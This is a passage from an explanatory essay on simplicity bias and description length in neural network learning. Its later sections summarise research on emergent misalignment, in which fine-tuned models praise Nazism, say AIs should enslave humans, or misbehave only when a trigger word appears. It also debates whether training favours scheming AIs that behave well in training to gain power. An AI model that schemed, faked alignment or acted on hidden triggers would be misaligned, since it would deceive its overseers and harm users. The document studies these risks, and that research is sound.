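*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that leaves out how learning happens, and instead studies the irreversible costs of learning in a finite time. That description fits the definition, but the loss-curve estimate depends on the course of training. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) redefines epiplexity as the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the hidden structure of its environment, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It keeps the compute-limited version for when that structure is inaccessible.

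*Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither way of estimating epiplexity provides a signal that takes little compute and that gradient descent could use on each batch of data. Researchers can compare data sets after training on them, but cannot easily train a network to increase its epiplexity directly.

Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated prices if it has to discover the patterns itself, but the prices' epiplexity can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code. Similarly, fine-tuning a pretrained model on a task should give a low EDL if the model already contains the rules for that task.

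## When several rules fit the training data, which one does a network learn?

When two rules fit the training data equally well, MDL selects the one that takes fewer bits to describe. If one fits better, the choice also depends on the amount of data. Suppose rule A takes 30 fewer bits to describe than rule B, but A is wrong on one example in 1,000 and B is always right. If each error adds 10 bits to the description of the labels, A's errors add an average of 0.01 bits per example, so B gives the shorter total description after about 3,000 examples.

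In a particular sample, the rules tie if A makes three errors, and B is ahead if A makes four or more. A sample of 3,000 examples has about a 35% chance of containing at least four errors.

The break-even point depends on how often the training data contain examples that A gets wrong.

| Share of training examples that A gets wrong | Examples needed before B is ahead |
|---|---|
| 2% | 150 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
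| 0.001% | 300,000 |
| None | B never gets ahead |

In the last row the two rules agree on every training example, so A keeps its 30-bit advantage however large the training set is. If the developer wanted B, the mistake appears only when the network meets the missing cases in use. The Occam bound does not apply to those cases, because they come from a different distribution from the training data.

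Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training labels without computing any rule's description length. Two rules that predict those labels perfectly have the same loss, so any preference between them must come from the network and the way it trains.

### Simple functions and random weights

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, looked for a preference for simple functions in networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 output bits, in a fixed order, fully describes the function a network computes. If a network trains on 64 of the inputs, 2^64 functions fit the training data perfectly, one for each possible set of outputs on the other 64.

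They measured a function's complexity K with a Lempel–Ziv method, which scans the list of outputs and counts how often a new pattern appears. A list of 128 zeros has a much lower complexity than a typical random list. They then set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K). Because probabilities correspond to code lengths, the network's random weights define a code in which simple functions have short codewords. A function that is 30 bits simpler than another is about a billion times as likely.

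The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, which almost exactly cancels this preference for simple functions, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If the preference were slightly weaker, with each function's probability falling as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 50.

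Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex ones that random weights nearly always produced one of them. The researchers trained each kind of network until it made no errors on 64 inputs, then tested it on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the ordinary network made far fewer errors on the test inputs, and it typically learned a function even simpler than the correct one. The network with the weaker preference typically learned one that was too complex. Both did poorly when the correct function was very complex.

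Mingard and colleagues used random draws of weights to predict how complex the functions learned by gradient descent would be. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity among the draws by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m training examples. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that trained networks learned, even though gradient descent does not draw weights at random. Training thus seems to favour functions that many weight settings produce, much as singular learning theory would suggest for solutions with a small learning coefficient. This would explain how training can favour short descriptions even though its objective does not measure description length.

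The evidence from larger networks is less direct. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a wider distribution of initial weights also led to more errors on new images, although every network fitted its training images perfectly. But the initial weights affect training as well as the preference for simple functions, and Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the probabilities of individual functions at that scale. A rule with a short program does not necessarily have a high probability in a given network. The parity rule has a very short program, yet the Transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained from random weights failed to learn it.

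### Shortcuts

A preference for simple rules helps only if the intended rule is simple. In photographs of birds, water in the background may predict a water bird almost as well as the bird's shape does. A network that relies on the background has learned a shortcut, which fails when a water bird stands on land.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which any one of several features was enough to predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to predict the label from it. One cut separates the two classes along the simplest feature, while other features require several cuts because the classes alternate in bands. Networks of three architectures all relied only on the simplest feature. Their predictions were no better than chance when the researchers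 scrambled that feature in the test data, but remained perfect when they scrambled all the others.

MDL selects the same rule, because using a second feature would lengthen the model's description without saving any bits on the labels. However, the number of pieces in a rule is a different measure of simplicity from its description length in bits. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

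A few training examples that distinguish the rules can change which one a network learns. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right rather than to collect the coin. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem.

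Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested the break-even calculation itself. If L is the length of a rule's description and D is the average number of excess bits it needs per label, rules A and B break even when the number of examples is

N = (L(B) − L(A)) / (D(A) − D(B))

In the earlier example this is 30/0.01, or 3,000.

Their networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. Each image also had a colour and a watermark, a small pattern of pixels along one edge. Both predicted the label, but their relationship to it varied between simulated environments. Colour was easy to use but not very reliable. The watermarks could predict the label better than the digit's shape could, but a network had to memorise many of them. To estimate L for each feature, the researchers scrambled the others, trained networks on growing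 amounts of data, and added up the excess loss, as in the prequential code. They then trained new networks on the full images and recorded the amount of data at which the networks switched from one feature to another.

The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they relied on the digit's shape. In the watermark experiments, they relied on shape first and switched to the watermarks as the training set grew. More data therefore made these networks less reliable in new environments. Increasing the number of different watermarks delayed the switch, as the formula predicts. The observed switches were gradual, because a network can use two features at once.

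The predictions matched the results impressively well, but the description lengths were measured using the same kind of network whose behaviour they predicted. A feature has a small L if such a network learns it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly networks learn each feature separately predicts which one a network will use when several are available, but it doesn't show that networks learn the rule with the shortest program.

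If the intended rule is likely to be complex, a developer may want to penalise simplicity. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that trivial solutions to problems such as vision are probably shortcuts, and uses a small network to detect them.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also teach a rule much broader than the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The resulting model also praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AIs should enslave humans, in response to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original model. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

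Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. Betley and colleagues report that up to 40% of these models' answers were misaligned. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on the same three subjects gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of unrelated prompts.

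A training set of bad medical advice fits both a narrow rule (give harmful answers to medical questions and behave normally otherwise) and a broad one (give harmful answers). Which rule is shorter to describe depends on what the model already contains. The narrow rule seems longer when written out in full, because it has to state where it applies. As a set of changes to a model that already behaves well, it might be shorter, because it leaves most behaviour alone. But if a single internal feature produces many kinds of harmful behaviour, the broad rule may take very few bits to describe, because the change only has to strengthen that feature. Several studies have found features of this kind.

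*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues used measures of efficiency and stability to show that a broadly misaligned solution is much easier to reach than a narrowly misaligned one. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes earlier work in which no method could keep the misalignment completely narrow.

Efficiency and stability are related to description length but are not the same as it. If a stable solution is one at a flat minimum, its weights take fewer bits to specify, but the total length also depends on a prior for the weights. An efficiency measure would be a code length only if it were expressed in bits under a code fixed in advance. Excess description length could provide a more direct test. Researchers could teach one copy of a model the narrow rule and another the broad one, using the same procedure,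 and compare how many bits each needed.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other questions at an equal or lower training loss. One would expect this if the narrow solution is hard to reach, but the schedule is only one of many things they could have varied.

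Other results do not fit the idea that the broad rule is easier to learn. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. When misalignment appeared, the models had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task. If the broad rule were easier to learn, we might expect it to appear early. Betley and colleagues doubt that learning the task and becoming misaligned are such separate stages, because in their runs the model was still improving at the task when misalignment began to grow. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a model as aligned until its misalignment was statistically significant, so they may have missed its start.

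Li, Dai and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the learned rule falls between narrow and fully general. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. Fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This correlation is somewhat inflated because it uses averages over groups of prompts and the best layer of each network. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by about half. Training on medical and financial advice changed the models' internals in similar directions, but training on medical advice and insecure code did not. A single short rule such as "be harmful" would not produce these results.

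The context of the training examples matters too. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Description length can explain this, because a model that follows instructions already predicts insecure code when a user requests it. Without the request, the model must change to fit the data, and a general change in its character is one change that would do so.

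### Simplicity arguments about scheming

A few unrelated questions are enough to reveal emergent misalignment. A system that deliberately behaved well during training would be much harder to detect. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls an AI a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs. A schemer and an honest system could give the same answer to every training example. The choice between them would then depend on the length of their own descriptions, as in the last row of the break-even table.

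One argument is that a preference for simplicity favours the schemer. An honest system needs the specific goal that its developers intended, which may take many bits to state. Doing well in training would serve almost any long-term goal a schemer might have, so training could give it a very simple one. In his version of the argument, Evan Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm.

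According to a related argument, far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so without further information we should take the possibility of a schemer seriously. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, restates the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to new problems, yet the network generalised.

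This is a good objection to giving every function the same probability, but it does not apply if we count weight settings or programs instead. Take all programs of exactly 1,000 bits, and suppose the computer ignores any bits after the working part. If the working part takes 100 bits, there are 2^900 ways to fill the rest, but only 2^870 if it takes 130. Counting programs therefore favours short rules. It predicts generalisation because a program for addition is far shorter than a list of the 992 sums, which would take about 14,000 bits. Several people made this point in the discussion below the essay.

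Free energy combines the two arguments. A schemer's description length is the energy, and the number of goals that would work equally well contributes the entropy. If there are a million such goals and each takes 20 bits to specify, their net description length is about zero, because choosing among them at random recovers the 20 bits. Comparing schemers with honest systems therefore means summing 2^(−L), where L is description length, over all the systems of each kind that fit the training data. Neither side has calculated these sums.

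Belrose and Pope also object that "simplicity" is ambiguous. If it means a short description in a language that gives short codewords to likely hypotheses, then calling schemers simple only repeats the claim that they are likely. Since a suitable language can give any hypothesis a short codeword, an intuition that some goal is simple is weak evidence of what a network will learn.

The simplicity argument assumes that simplicity is measured by a program's length and not its running time, as in Solomonoff's measure, and that the goal has its own separate description. Carlsmith calls this a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine". If this picture is accurate, replacing a complex goal with a simple one saves bits and changes nothing else. But Carlsmith doubts that human minds work this way, and an AI's goals may likewise emerge from many interacting habits and impulses, with no separate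 part to replace. Belrose and Pope add that keeping a general engine ready for any goal takes a lot of resources, so training will usually produce something more specialised.

A schemer also has to work out when to behave well. If this adds 50 bits to its description and the simpler goal removes only 30, the honest system has the shorter description. If the system already needs the same planning ability for its ordinary work, scheming may add almost no bits. In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith wrote that the additional reasoning seems more important than the simpler goal, and judged simplicity arguments weak partly for this reason. A measure that also counts running time, often called a speed prior, would count against schemers too, because they have to track both the truth and the false account they give.

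Belrose and Pope prefer to argue from the known biases of neural networks, which they think make scheming very unlikely (perhaps 0.1%). They argue that networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which makes long chains of reasoning difficult, and that they tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. These biases concern depth and smoothness, not code length, and neither rules scheming out. Models that write out their reasoning can follow longer chains than a single pass through the network allows. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. This shows that networks can learn such switches when the training data require them, but not that they would develop them otherwise.

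Even if schemers had the shortest description, gradient descent might not find one. It changes the weights in small steps, each of which must improve performance. Carlsmith points out that slightly extending the time horizon of a short-term goal may not improve performance until the system has a reason to scheme. He does not consider this decisive, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are often wrong, as they were about the evolution of the eye.

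Developers can also try to supply the missing training examples. Suppose they wanted a system to collect as many gold coins as possible within each training episode, but it learned to collect as many as possible over all time. They can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins later, and train it to take the coins now. Each choice distinguishes the two goals, so the unwanted one starts to lose bits. But Carlsmith notes that this works reliably only before the system understands that it is in training. After that, a schemer could take the coins now to keep its goal, and the example would no longer distinguish it from an honest system.
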